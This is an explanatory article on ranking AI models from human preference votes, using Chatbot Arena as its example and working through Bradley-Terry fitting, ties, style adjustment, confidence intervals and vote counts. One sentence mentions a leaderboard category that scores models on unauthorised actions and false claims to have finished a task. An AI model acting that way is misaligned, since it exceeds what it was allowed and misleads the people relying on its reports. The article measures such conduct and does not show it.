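# Comparing AI outputs with human judgements: preference rankings, their statistical uncertainty, and their use in alignment and safety decisions

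## What does it mean to evaluate an AI model against human preferences?

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces another, the response. Evaluating a model against human preferences means showing people its responses, asking which they prefer or how good they find them, and turning the answers into a score. Developers use these scores to compare models, to train new ones and to help decide whether a model is fit for release. How far they can rely on a score for any of these uses depends on how the judgements behind it were made.

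Most tests score language models without asking people which answers they prefer. A typical benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a program counts how often the model's answers match the key. Such a test is inexpensive, and anyone can repeat it. But a request for a holiday itinerary or a condolence letter has no answer key, because dozens of responses could be good in different ways and sensible readers may disagree about which is best. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes one of the most cited public rankings of AI models, lists other problems with fixed tests. Questions that have circulated for a while can end up in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory, and questions with set answers look little like the conversations people have with chatbots.

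The platform in that paper began in 2023 as a student project at UC Berkeley. It was called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. It is a good running example because its builders published how its parts work.

### Votes and grades

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better one. Visitors who can't choose may continue the conversation until they can, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows which model wrote each response only after the vote. Each such judgement is called a pairwise comparison, or vote, and a model's win rate against another model is the share of comparisons in which people prefer its response.

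The alternative is to grade each response on its own, for example with a mark out of ten or a pass or fail against a written standard. Grading can show that two responses to a medical question are both dangerous, whereas a vote for the less dangerous one still makes it the winner. But people use marks differently, and one reader may give a seven to a response that another would give a five. Arena's builders chose comparisons for this reason, since they saw no easy way to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. The drawback is that a vote records only which response won, not how large the gap was or whether either response was any good, though the "both are bad" button recovers a little of this information.

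Human judges are also slow and, except on free websites, usually have to be paid, so developers often use AI judges or reward models instead. An AI judge is a language model instructed to grade a response or choose between two. A reward model is trained on human preferences to give any new response a score that predicts how much people would like it. Anyone can read and edit an AI judge's instructions, but a reward model's standard is implicit in the examples it learned from. Developers use reward models mostly when training another model, which produces far more responses than people could read. Both tools predict human judgements, so someone has to measure how often the predictions are wrong.

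### From prompts to a decision

An evaluation starts with prompts. Visitors to Arena write their own, and when its builders sorted these prompts by topic, they found about 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1% of the total. A company testing its own product would more likely use its users' past requests. The models then respond to the prompts. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a better or worse response on another run. Settings also affect the responses, and Arena lists some models at more than one effort level, each with its own score.

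Arena selects the two models each visitor compares, favouring pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most, typically models of similar strength. Its builders discard conversations that mention a model's or company's name, because a voter who knows the brand may be voting for it. They also tested a method for flagging visitors whose votes depart from the historical pattern.

The votes then have to be converted into scores, but they are spread thinly across pairs of models. Arena's (2026) text leaderboard of 22 November listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. That many models make 90,951 possible pairs, an average of about 100 votes per pair, and the votes are not evenly distributed. Models are also added and removed over time, so many pairs will never have been compared. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one score and makes the probability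 of winning depend on the difference between two scores. Beside each score, Arena gives a confidence interval and a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could hold given all models' intervals.

Arena publishes the results as a ranking. A developer may use the preferences to train the next model to produce more of what people chose, or may consider the results alongside other tests before a release. Some of this happens before the public knows that a model exists. Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image collected votes on Arena under the code name "Nano-Banana", and Arena's news page (2026) reports more than 300 pre-release tests by April 2025.

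A mistake early in this chain affects every later step. If the prompts are unlike the ones that matter for the decision, careful fitting won't correct the problem.

### What a score estimates

Nobody can collect every vote that people might cast, so a win rate from a sample of votes is an estimate of a larger quantity. For two models A and B that quantity is

W(A, B) is the probability that a judge asked question *q* picks A's response over B's, averaged over prompts from a population *P* and judges from a population *J*.

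Change *P*, *J* or *q* and the true value changes, even though both models stay exactly as they were.

The choice of prompts can greatly change a model's win rate. The builders of Arena took 30 prompts from each of seven topics and had an AI judge compare OpenAI's GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an openly released model from Meta. GPT-4's win rate was 97% on programming games in Python, 73% on database queries, 67% on poetry and 53% on film recommendations. Its overall win rate over Llama therefore depends on the mix of topics. A test split evenly between game programming and film recommendations would put it at 75%, while a test with one part programming to nine parts films would put it at 58%. A reader who saw only the final figure could not tell which mix produced it.

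Current rankings also differ by task. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese news site IT之家, covers the last week of November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first for general text and fourth for building web pages. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first for web pages and eighth for text, at a slightly different effort setting. The site warns readers against comparing scores across the lists.

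*Chatbot Arena* compares its data with an older set of preferences from the developer Anthropic. The older set is larger, with 338,704 conversations to Arena's 243,329 at the time. But those conversations came from 143 people, about 2,400 each, while Arena's came from 90,051 people. More conversations with the same 143 people would measure their preferences more precisely, but would not show what anyone else prefers.

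The question is the easiest of the three to overlook. Arena asks voters which response is better and lets them decide what "better" means. If it asked which response contained fewer factual errors, some of the votes would change. In October 2026 Arena added a category for alignment, which covers, among other things, unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reported that several OpenAI models led the preliminary list. A month later, the top ten for general text contained no OpenAI models. The two lists come from different dates and probably from different kinds of task, so the question may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer could truthfully advertise a high place on either list.

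### Random error and bias

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B. Another 100 votes from the same kinds of people on the same kinds of prompts would probably give a slightly different count, 57 perhaps, or 64. The standard error measures the typical size of that wobble. For a share *p* from *n* independent votes it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the result gives a 95% confidence interval, here from 50.4% to 69.6%. The 95% describes the procedure: if many people each gathered 100 votes and computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true win rate. So 60 wins in 100 is compatible with A being barely better than B and also with A winning seven times in ten. The formula takes the votes to be independent. A hundred votes from one enthusiast would not earn an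 interval this narrow for the population at large.

With 30 prompts, the 53% win rate for films above has an interval of roughly 35% to 71%, so we can't tell from this test which model gave better film recommendations. The gap between films and game programming, however, is more than four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

Random error shrinks with the square root of *n*, the number of votes, so halving the interval takes four times as many votes. In the weekly list that IT之家 printed, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1527 ± 10 from 4,255 votes, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1503 ± 3 from 84,109. Arena scores use a scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Between evenly matched models, 10 points correspond to about 1.5 percentage points of win rate, which matches the margin of error the simple formula gives for 4,255 votes.

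Bias is a different kind of error, a consistent gap between a procedure's average result and the quantity someone wants to know. Suppose a buyer wants to know which of two models gives more accurate answers, and model A is more accurate in 52% of cases. A also writes longer answers, which voters tend to reward, so it gets 60% of the votes. After 100 votes, the interval runs from 50% to 70%, which includes 52%. After 10,000 votes, it runs from 59% to 61%. The extra votes leave the 8-point bias unchanged, but the narrower interval excludes the correct figure and might make the buyer too confident in the wrong one. The interval's width reflects only random error, so detecting the bias requires information from outside the votes, such as expert accuracy checks on a sample of the same responses.

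Whether a score is biased also depends on how it is used. In January 2024, 77% of Arena's conversations were in English. That may hardly matter to a company with English-speaking customers, but the ranking could be inaccurate for a Spanish-language service, which couldn't work out the size or direction of the error from the ranking alone.

### Arena's size and business

The platform opened in April 2023 and had about 240,000 votes by January 2024. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported more than 1.5 million in their slides for *Chatbot Arena* at a machine-learning conference that year, and the count passed 3 million in April 2025. In *$100M in eight months*, a letter of June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported over 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

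*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of comparisons as more than 10 million, but this resembles Arena's count of monthly visitors more than its count of votes. Arena runs separate leaderboards for text, images, video, web pages and other work, so the useful total for judging any one ranking is the one printed beside it. For text in November, that was 9.2 million.

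Voting and reading the rankings are free. Arena makes its money from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025 that gives developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. The service was earning revenue at a rate of $30 million a year by December 2025 and $100 million a year by June 2026. Both figures scale up a shorter period to a full year, and Constantin notes that customers pay for what they use, so neither figure represents a year of secured income. Investors still valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and, according to UA.News, at $3.1 billion in October.

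In its January funding announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it works with, and said they use its evaluations to improve their models for "production use cases and user preferences". Its public ranking includes models from all three. LMArena therefore earns money from companies it ranks, and those companies use its evaluations partly to make models that its voters will like more.

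## How are votes turned into a ranking?

The simplest way to rank models is by the share of votes they won. That works if every model meets the same opponents equally often, but otherwise a model can rank higher by facing weaker opponents. Arena has never matched its models that evenly. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for uneven matching by estimating all the models' strengths together, so each model's estimate depends on both its record and the strength of the opponents it met.

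### The Bradley-Terry model

Give each AI model one score, *a* for A and *b* for B. The probability that A wins a vote against B is then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*))).

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The odds of A winning are exp(*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the two scores, so the score difference is the logarithm of the odds. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) writes the same formula as a ratio of strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A is expected to win 3/(3 + 1) of the votes, or three in four.

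Odds multiply along a chain. If A has odds of 2 to 1 over B, and B has odds of 3 to 1 over C, then A must have odds of 6 to 1 over C, even if nobody has compared A with C. This rule lets 427 scores give the odds for all 90,951 pairs, but it is a strong assumption about voters.

The fit chooses the scores that make the votes people actually cast as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. Write *w*(A, B) for the number of times A beat B. The logarithm of the probability of all the votes, the log-likelihood, is

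ℓ = sum over pairs of [*w*(A, B) ln P(A beats B) + *w*(B, A) ln P(B beats A)].

To find the highest point, take the slope of ℓ as A's score changes. For the votes between A and B, the slope is

*w*(A, B) × (1 − P(A beats B)) − *w*(B, A) × P(A beats B) = *w*(A, B) − *n*(A, B) × P(A beats B),

where *n*(A, B) is the number of votes between them. At the maximum these slopes add up to zero over all of A's opponents, so

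A's observed wins = the sum over opponents B of *n*(A, B) × P(A beats B).

The right-hand side is A's expected number of wins given the scores. Fitting adjusts the scores until every model's expected wins equal its observed wins. For a given schedule of comparisons, the result therefore depends only on each model's total number of wins, not on whether those wins came against strong or weak opponents.

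These formulas use only differences between scores, so adding 50 to every score changes none of the predictions. Whoever fits the scores therefore has to choose a reference point. *Chatbot Arena* sets one model's score to zero, and according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), the public leaderboard fixed the open model Mixtral-8x7B at 1,114. Readers can interpret a score of 1,500 only by comparing it with other models' scores from the same fit.

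If voters never compare models in one group with models in another, the votes can't determine the gap between the two groups' scores. A model that wins every vote also has no finite best score, because raising its score always improves the likelihood. One remedy is to add a small penalty on large scores, as Arena does in an extended version of its statistical model.

Developers train reward models with the same likelihood, except that each response gets a score instead of each model.

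### A worked example with three models

Suppose people compare three models in 300 votes. A beats B in 60 of 100, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A beats C in 70 of 100. A has 130 wins, B has 100 and C has 70. Because A's record mirrors C's, we can put B at 0, A at *s* and C at −*s*. A's expected wins must equal 130, so

100/(1 + exp(−*s*)) + 100/(1 + exp(−2*s*)) = 130.

Trying *s* = 0.40 gives 128.9 wins, which is too few, and 0.42 gives 130.2, slightly too many, so the solution is about 0.417.

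Arena uses the chess-style Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. In the formula's units, those odds correspond to a lead of ln 10, or about 2.303. Multiplying the formula's scores by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, therefore converts them to Elo points, giving A +72, B 0 and C −72. Adding 1,000 to each would give the more familiar-looking 1,072, 1,000 and 928 without changing any prediction.

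| Comparison | Votes won | Win rate from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 of 100 | 60.3% |
| B against C | 60 of 100 | 60.3% |
| A against C | 70 of 100 | 69.7% |

The predictions differ slightly from the votes because the model has only two score differences to fit three win rates. A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the win rates for A over B and B over C imply odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or 69.2%, while the actual votes gave 70%. The fitted model therefore predicts slightly more than 60% for the first two comparisons and slightly less than 70% for the third. These gaps are far smaller than the random error in 100 votes, so they are no reason to doubt the model.

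Readers who find points hard to interpret can convert them back into win rates. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which ranks AI coding systems by having people play the browser games the systems build, reports each system's expected win rate against an average opponent. In the example, these rates would be 65% for A, 50% for B and 35% for C.

### Why Arena stopped updating scores after every vote

Arena originally used the Elo system itself, which updates ratings one game at a time. After each vote,

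new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − predicted probability of winning),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* controls the size of the step. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 and *K* is 32. A wins the first vote and rises to 1,016, while B falls to 984. The ratings now give A a 54.6% chance of winning the next vote, so when A loses it, A drops by 17.5 points to 998.5. If A had lost first and won second, it would have finished at 1,001.5. Each model has one win in both cases, but the order of the votes determines which one ranks higher.

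This is reasonable for chess players, who improve and decline, so their recent games should count for more. Players around the world can also update their ratings without waiting for a central calculation. Neither advantage matters much to Arena, which has every vote on file and mostly ranks models that don't change.

Arena's builders explained their switch to Bradley-Terry in a December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* post, when the site had just over 130,000 votes. They had struggled to find a *K* that kept ratings stable while letting new models climb quickly. As a temporary solution, they shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and combined the resulting ratings, but this made the confidence intervals too wide. Fitting Bradley-Terry to all the votes at once removes the effect of order. The average ratings and the rankings barely changed, so the main improvements were stability and a better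 measure of uncertainty.

Elo fits the same formula one vote at a time. Arena notes that such a procedure never converges, which is useful when the models or voters are changing but a drawback otherwise.

Fitting all the votes at once assumes that each model stays the same, but a company can change a model without announcing it or changing its public name. Arena had been combining votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When its builders separated them, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that implies a 57% win rate for the March version. People may have preferred the March version, or Arena's visitors may have changed over the summer. The two versions had also faced different opponents, because the March version was removed before several newer models arrived. The team put the March version back on the site, and its win rates held up over about 1,000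 new votes, which makes it more likely that people did prefer it.

### Ties

The Bradley-Terry formula does not account for ties, but voters often choose them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that 35% of votes between unrelated models were ties. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The software does this by entering each tie once as a win and once as a loss, each with half the weight of a decisive vote.

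How ties are counted can change the scores substantially. Suppose A wins 45 votes against B, loses 25 and ties 30. If each tie counts as half a win, A has 60 wins out of 100 and leads by 70 points. If the analyst drops the ties, A has 45 wins out of 70 and leads by 102 points. The 70-point lead takes account of how often voters saw no difference, while the 102-point lead describes only the votes in which they did. Under the half-win rule, the predicted 60% includes half of the ties, so it is higher than the 45% of votes that A actually won.

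Another option is to predict ties directly. In Davidson's model, which Bakshi and colleagues use as a check, a score lead of *d* gives the three outcomes these relative weights:

A wins: exp(*d*/2); B wins: exp(−*d*/2); tie: *ν*.

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the probability of that outcome. With equal scores and *ν* = 1, each outcome has a probability of one third. A larger *ν* makes ties more likely.

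*3D GameDev Arena* counts a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, while *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), a reanalysis of Arena's votes, leaves these votes out. Under the half-win rule, two dangerous responses affect the scores exactly as two excellent ones would.

### Choosing pairs and weighting votes

A site that can choose which models visitors compare can get more information from the same number of votes. The sampling rule in *Chatbot Arena* puts a number on how much one more vote would reduce a pair's uncertainty. If a pair has a win rate of *p* after *n* votes, that reduction is

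√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) − √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1)).

An extra vote reduces the standard error of a pair's estimated win rate, *p*, most when the contest is close (*p* near one half) and the pair has few votes. For two evenly matched models, the reduction is about 30 times as large after 100 votes as after 1,000.

Arena's current policy for selecting models is less finely tuned. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), publicly available models usually have equal chances of appearing, but new and leading ones get extra votes. Every comparison includes at least one public model, and at least 20% include only public models. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard.

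Collecting extra votes on one pair of models can change the ranking when Bradley-Terry doesn't describe voters perfectly. If it did, the extra votes would only make the scores more precise. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 of 100 votes. Every model wins 100 of its 200 votes, so the fit gives all three the same score. If the site instead collects 1,000 votes between A and B, and A still wins 60%, the fit puts A 30 points above C and B 30 points below C, even though C still beats A and loses to B.

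The remedy is to weight each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears. Each of the 1,000 votes between A and B would then count for a tenth as much as a vote on any other pair, and the three scores would be equal again. Arena's builders used such weights in their 2024 paper so that the scores would reflect all pairs equally. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company introduced an improved version in July 2025 because new models start with few votes and retired models can't gain any more.

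Weighting makes the ranking less certain. If one pair of models has 50 votes and another has 5,000, each vote in the smaller group counts 100 times as much, so chance variation in those 50 votes has a larger effect on the ranking. Arena reported wider confidence intervals and more ties in the ranking after it began weighting votes.

Arena's policy also states that weighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. This claim is too strong for pairs of models that have no chance of being compared. If one model was removed before another was added, there are no votes between them to weight, and their score difference depends entirely on chains of comparisons through other models.

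### What Arena-Rank computes

In December 2025 LMArena released Arena-Rank, the open-source software behind its leaderboards. The basic input is a table with one row per vote, naming the two models and the winner. The software fits Bradley-Terry scores, with optional weights, and returns each model's score and confidence interval. It calculates the intervals from a formula, whereas the older code refitted the ranking to many resampled sets of votes. This change and others made the software more than 30 times faster.

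In an example on LMArena's *Arena-Rank* page, based on public votes from July 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,124 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 1,093. That gap corresponds to a predicted 54% win rate for Gemini against Grok. These scores come from a separate fit, so comparing them with scores on Arena's own leaderboard would be meaningless.

Arena decides which votes to count before the package calculates the ranking. In July 2025 it strengthened two filters. One limits repeats of the most common prompts and removes around 10% of all votes. The other removes conversations in which a visitor tried to find out which model was answering, fewer than 4% of the total. Outsiders can check the calculation and try different settings, but they can't reproduce the current leaderboard exactly because Arena publishes only part of its data.

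### Style control

Software for fitting Bradley-Terry usually treats it as a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several numbers. Each vote becomes a row with one column per model, containing +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the one on the right and 0 for the others. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model wins. The regression coefficients are the models' scores.

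Adding more columns makes it possible to estimate how other features of the responses affect votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. With length alone, the model becomes

log-odds that A beats B = (*a* − *b*) + *γz*,

where *z* = (length of A's response − length of B's)/(sum of the two lengths), and *γ* measures how strongly length affects the vote. Dividing by the sum puts a given difference in proportion. Between responses of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), *z* is 0.02 in size. Between responses of 20 and 40 tokens, it is 0.33.

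Suppose A's responses are always twice as long as B's, so *z* is 1/3, and A wins 60% of the votes. The plain fit puts A about 70 points ahead. If fitting all the votes gives *γ* = 0.9, length accounts for 0.30 of the 0.405 log-odds in A's favour. The remaining 0.105 is a lead of about 18 points, or a predicted win rate of about 53% if the responses were equally long. The votes between A and B alone could not provide this estimate, because the length ratio never varies. The estimate of *γ* has to come from other comparisons, and using it here assumes that length has the same effect.

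Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect of the style features. Adjusting for style moved the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

Adjusting for style can also remove real differences in quality. A longer response may be better because it explains its reasoning, and the regression can't separate the value of the explanation from the appeal of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised experiments to do so. The effect of style may also differ by task, which is why Arena's search leaderboard returned to plain Bradley-Terry as its default in August 2025. Even with a perfect adjustment, whether a ranking should ignore style would depend on what voters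 value.

Arena also uses extra columns to correct for problems with the voting process. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. In these votes, people favoured the response on the left and models made by the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a column for each effect in May, before including the votes in its leaderboards. The case for these adjustments is clearer than for length, because appearing on the left doesn't make a response better.

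### When one score per model is not enough

Giving each model a single score cannot describe the circle of A, B and C above, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. Preferences can form a circle when models have different strengths. A might be best at poetry, B at programming and C at travel advice, so the result of each pairing depends on which of these matters most to the people comparing those two models.

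*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined a selection of models from one of Arena's early public datasets. It found that GPT-4 beat each of the others in more than half of their head-to-head votes, but that the win rates as a whole did not fit a consistent order. A buyer who only wanted the best of these models could still choose GPT-4 with some confidence, but the ranking below it would be less certain. Some of the inconsistencies may be due to chance, particularly in pairs with few votes.

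Bakshi and colleagues tested the more demanding assumption that odds multiply along a chain. For each pair of models, they compared the head-to-head result with the result implied by votes against shared opponents. The two agreed very well for unrelated models. For related models, such as two versions or sizes of the same system, the head-to-head votes were more one-sided than the scores implied. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. These percentages correspond to leads of 105 and 73 points.

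Bakshi and colleagues suggest this happens because similar models differ in only a few details. If one is better on those details, voters notice it consistently, whereas a choice between very different responses depends more on taste. To measure the effect, they multiplied the score difference by a factor that Bradley-Terry fixes at 1. They estimated it at 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% win rate to 76%.

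The result for versions is less certain than the others because it falls to 1.19 when ties count as half wins. A set of newer votes pointed in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so it matters little to someone reading the ranking. It matters more to a company deciding whether to replace a model with its successor. The company should compare the two models directly instead of subtracting their scores.

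### Different algorithms, different rankings

Different algorithms can also produce different rankings from the same votes. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method on two sets of human judgements. Glicko adds a measure of uncertainty to each Elo rating. The Markov chain method simulates many walkers that move from model to model, usually towards the winner of a comparison, and ranks the models by number of visits.

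The first dataset had 244,978 comparisons of 57 Arena models, with between 954 and 30,416 per model. The second came from a controlled test called SLAM and had 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, with roughly equal numbers for each. Daynauth and colleagues looked for groups of three models in which voters preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and checked whether each algorithm kept that order. They also held out a quarter of the data from fitting and had each algorithm predict the winners in it. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a perfect score of 1.

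| Algorithm | Orders kept, Arena | Orders kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Bradley-Terry kept the most orders in both datasets, but Elo correctly predicted more winners on Arena's votes. On the balanced data, the algorithms predicted winners about equally well. This suggests the choice of algorithm matters most when some models have far more comparisons than others, as on Arena. Even there, the Elo and Bradley-Terry rankings were close, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation between the Markov chain and Elo rankings was 0.74.

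Neither test fully establishes which algorithm is best. SLAM has about 52 comparisons per pair, so if people truly prefer one model 55% of the time, the other will come out ahead by chance roughly a quarter of the time. An algorithm that ranks the pair the other way may therefore be right. F1 measures whether an algorithm picks the correct winner, but not whether a predicted 60% chance of winning should have been 80%. That matters because Arena scores are also meant to show the size of a lead.

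Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley-Terry's weaker predictions to its overestimating dominant models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. This seems to conflict with how Bradley-Terry is fitted, which makes each model's expected wins equal its observed wins. The scores could overestimate GPT-4 Turbo's wins against some opponents, but in the votes used for the fit they would have to underestimate its wins against others by the same total. Elo predicted better, but its accuracy varied the most when Daynauth and colleagues changed its settings. It worked best with a *K* below the usual 32, so anyone using it has to tune a setting that Bradley-Terry doesn't have.

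## How certain is the ranking?

A fitted ranking always puts some model first, even when the votes barely separate the leaders. In the three-model example, A leads B by 72 points after 300 votes, with a margin of error of ±57 points.

### Where the margin of error comes from

A won 60 of the 100 votes between A and B. This result is about 7.5 times as probable if A's true win rate is 60% as it is if the rate is 50%. Equal strength therefore explains the votes poorly, but not so poorly that it can be ruled out. If A had won 600 of 1,000 votes, the ratio would be over 500 million. More votes make the log-likelihood ℓ fall more steeply on either side of its peak, so fewer scores are compatible with the votes.

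The curvature of ℓ measures how sharp the peak is. For *n* votes between two models with a fitted win rate of *p*,

curvature = *n* × *p*(1 − *p*), and the standard error of the score difference = 1/√curvature.

The direct votes have a curvature of 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. That gives a standard error of 0.204, or 35 Elo points after multiplying by 173.7. On these votes alone, A leads by 70 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 140.

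The votes comparing A and B with C narrow this interval. Using the fitted win rates, the curvature is 23.94 for A against B, 23.94 for B against C and 21.11 for A against C. Estimating A's lead over B through C adds two uncertain differences, so their variances (the squared standard errors, or 1/curvature) also add: 1/21.11 + 1/23.94 = 1/11.22. The route through C therefore has a curvature of 11.22, and adding the 23.94 from the direct votes gives 35.16. The standard error is 1/√35.16 = 0.169, or 29.3 points, so A's lead is 72 ± 57. That interval runs from 15 to 130 points, or a win rate between 52% and 68%.

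### Robust errors and the bootstrap

This calculation is correct only if Bradley-Terry gives the right probability for every pair, every vote is a clear win or loss, and every vote counts once. Arena's data meet none of these conditions. A robust or "sandwich" standard error uses the spread of the actual votes around the predictions instead of the spread that the formula implies. For a single score difference,

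variance = (sum of squared slopes)/(curvature)²,

where a vote's slope is its outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, ½ for a tie) minus the predicted probability of a win. If the model is right and there are no ties, the sum of squared slopes equals the curvature on average, and the variance is 1/curvature as before. In the version for many models, the votes' spread sits between two copies of the inverse curvature, hence the name.

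In the earlier case, A won 45 votes, lost 25 and tied 30. Counting ties as half wins gives 60% and a curvature of 24. The squared slopes add up to 45 × 0.4² + 25 × 0.6² + 30 × 0.1² = 16.5, so the sandwich formula gives a margin of 58 points. The plain formula gives 70 because it doesn't account for ties falling closer to the prediction than wins or losses do. Weighting votes can instead make the plain formula's margin too narrow. If 50 votes each carry a weight of 100, the plain formula treats them as 5,000 votes and gives a margin ten times too narrow, while the sandwich formula still treats them as 50.

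*Chatbot Arena* points out that these intervals remain valid in large samples even when Bradley-Terry is wrong. In that case they cover the best-fitting score. In the circle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three models could have narrow intervals around the same score, which would not show which model beats which.

The bootstrap estimates an interval by resampling the votes. The analyst draws 300 votes at random from the original 300, putting each one back before drawing the next, then refits the ranking and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of A's lead across these refits estimates its sampling error. Arena's builders compared a version of this method with the sandwich formula in simulations and chose the formula because its intervals were narrower in large samples. The formula's intervals contained the true scores about as often as intended. However, the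 builders generated the votes from the Bradley-Terry model itself and ran only 20 trials per setting, so the simulations don't show how the intervals perform with real voters.

### The difference between two models

Leaderboards print an interval beside each score, but someone choosing between two models needs an interval for the difference. If C is the reference point, with its score fixed at 0, the example gives A 145 ± 59 and B 72 ± 57. These intervals overlap, but A's lead over B is 72 ± 57, which excludes zero. Treating the two errors as independent would give a margin of √(59² + 57²) = 82 and wrongly suggest that the votes can't separate A from B. The errors aren't independent because both scores are measured against C. If C had an unlucky run, A and B both look too strong, and this shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Changing the reference point would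 change the margin on every score but not on any difference.

Two models with overlapping intervals aren't necessarily tied. On a large leaderboard, the errors of two scores may be close to independent. In that case, models at 1,520 ± 10 and 1,503 ± 10 have overlapping intervals, but their difference is 17 ± 14, which excludes zero.

### How many votes does it take to separate two models?

Before collecting votes, a developer can work out how many it needs. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude a tie if the lead is real. For direct, decisive votes between two models, the number is roughly

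*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/(*p* − 0.5)²,

where *p* is the true win rate, 1.96 comes from the interval and 0.84 from the power. A 10-point lead is a win rate of 51.4%, which requires about 9,500 votes.

| True lead | Win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | 37,900 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 380 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 100 |

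If 35% of votes are ties, it takes about 14,600 votes to get 9,500 decisive ones. If the two models never face each other, only similar opponents whose scores are already well known, each model needs about 19,000 decisive votes, or 38,000 in total, because the difference between their scores includes the errors of both. In the November ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,255 votes across all opponents.

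Choosing pairs of models carefully saves some votes. In a simulation by Arena's builders, random pairing needed 54% more votes than their sampling rule to reach the same precision on head-to-head win rates, but only 5% more (17,200 against 16,400) for the models' scores.

### Repeat voters and repeated prompts

All these numbers treat each vote as separate evidence. But suppose the 100 votes between A and B came from 20 people who voted five times each. Someone who likes A's tone will probably vote for A again, so that person's fifth vote adds less than a first vote from somebody new. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction that social scientists use, the clustered standard error:

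(clustered SE)² = SE² + (1/*n*²) × the sum of (*x* − *m*)(*y* − *m*),

where *m* is the average outcome, *x* and *y* are two votes by the same person, and the sum counts each such pair in both orders. If a person's votes tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. When everyone casts *k* votes and any two votes by one person have a correlation of *ρ*, the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). With five votes each and a correlation of 0.3, that is 1.48. The interval around A's 60% win rate widens from 50–70% to 46–74%, and A's lead could now be chance.

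The same formula shows how much precision Anthropic's older data set loses because its comparisons come from only 143 people. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often people prefer the longer response, and two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The data set's 338,704 comparisons would then be equivalent to about 1,400 independent votes. Arena's 243,329 comparisons, at an average of 2.7 per person, would be equivalent to about 208,000, or somewhat fewer if a small group of enthusiasts cast many of them.

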